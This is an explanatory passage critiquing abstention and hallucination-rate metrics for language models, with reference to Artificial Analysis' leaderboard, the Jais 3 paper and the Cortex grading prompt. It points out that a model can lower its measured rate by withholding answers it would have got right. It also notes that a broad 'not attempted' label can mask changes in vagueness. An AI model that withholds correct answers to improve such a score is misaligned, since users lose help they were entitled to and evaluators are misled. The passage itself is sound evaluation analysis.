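Under Artificial Analysis' definition, a model can lower its rate by withholding correct answers. If the original model abstained on all 180 claims it had judged correctly and changed nothing else, its rate would fall from 75% to 30%. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate on the company's leaderboard, *All evaluations*, at 4%. It therefore abstained on about 96% of the questions it didn't answer correctly, but the rate doesn't show how many it answered correctly.

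*Jais 3* (2026), which describes a family of Arabic-centred models, plots the reverse of this rate (the share of non-correct responses that are abstentions) against a knowledge score. Showing both measures is better than showing either alone. The paper says the rate measures what a model does "when it does not know", but the model may have been able to answer some of the questions it abstained on, as in the forced-answer tests by Ling and colleagues.

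The non-committal category can be too broad. The grading prompt in *Cortex* (2026) uses a single label, NOT_ATTEMPTED, for refusals, statements that the model doesn't know, and answers that are "too vague to make a factual claim". If fine-tuning only made vague answers more specific, an evaluator using this prompt would report less abstention.
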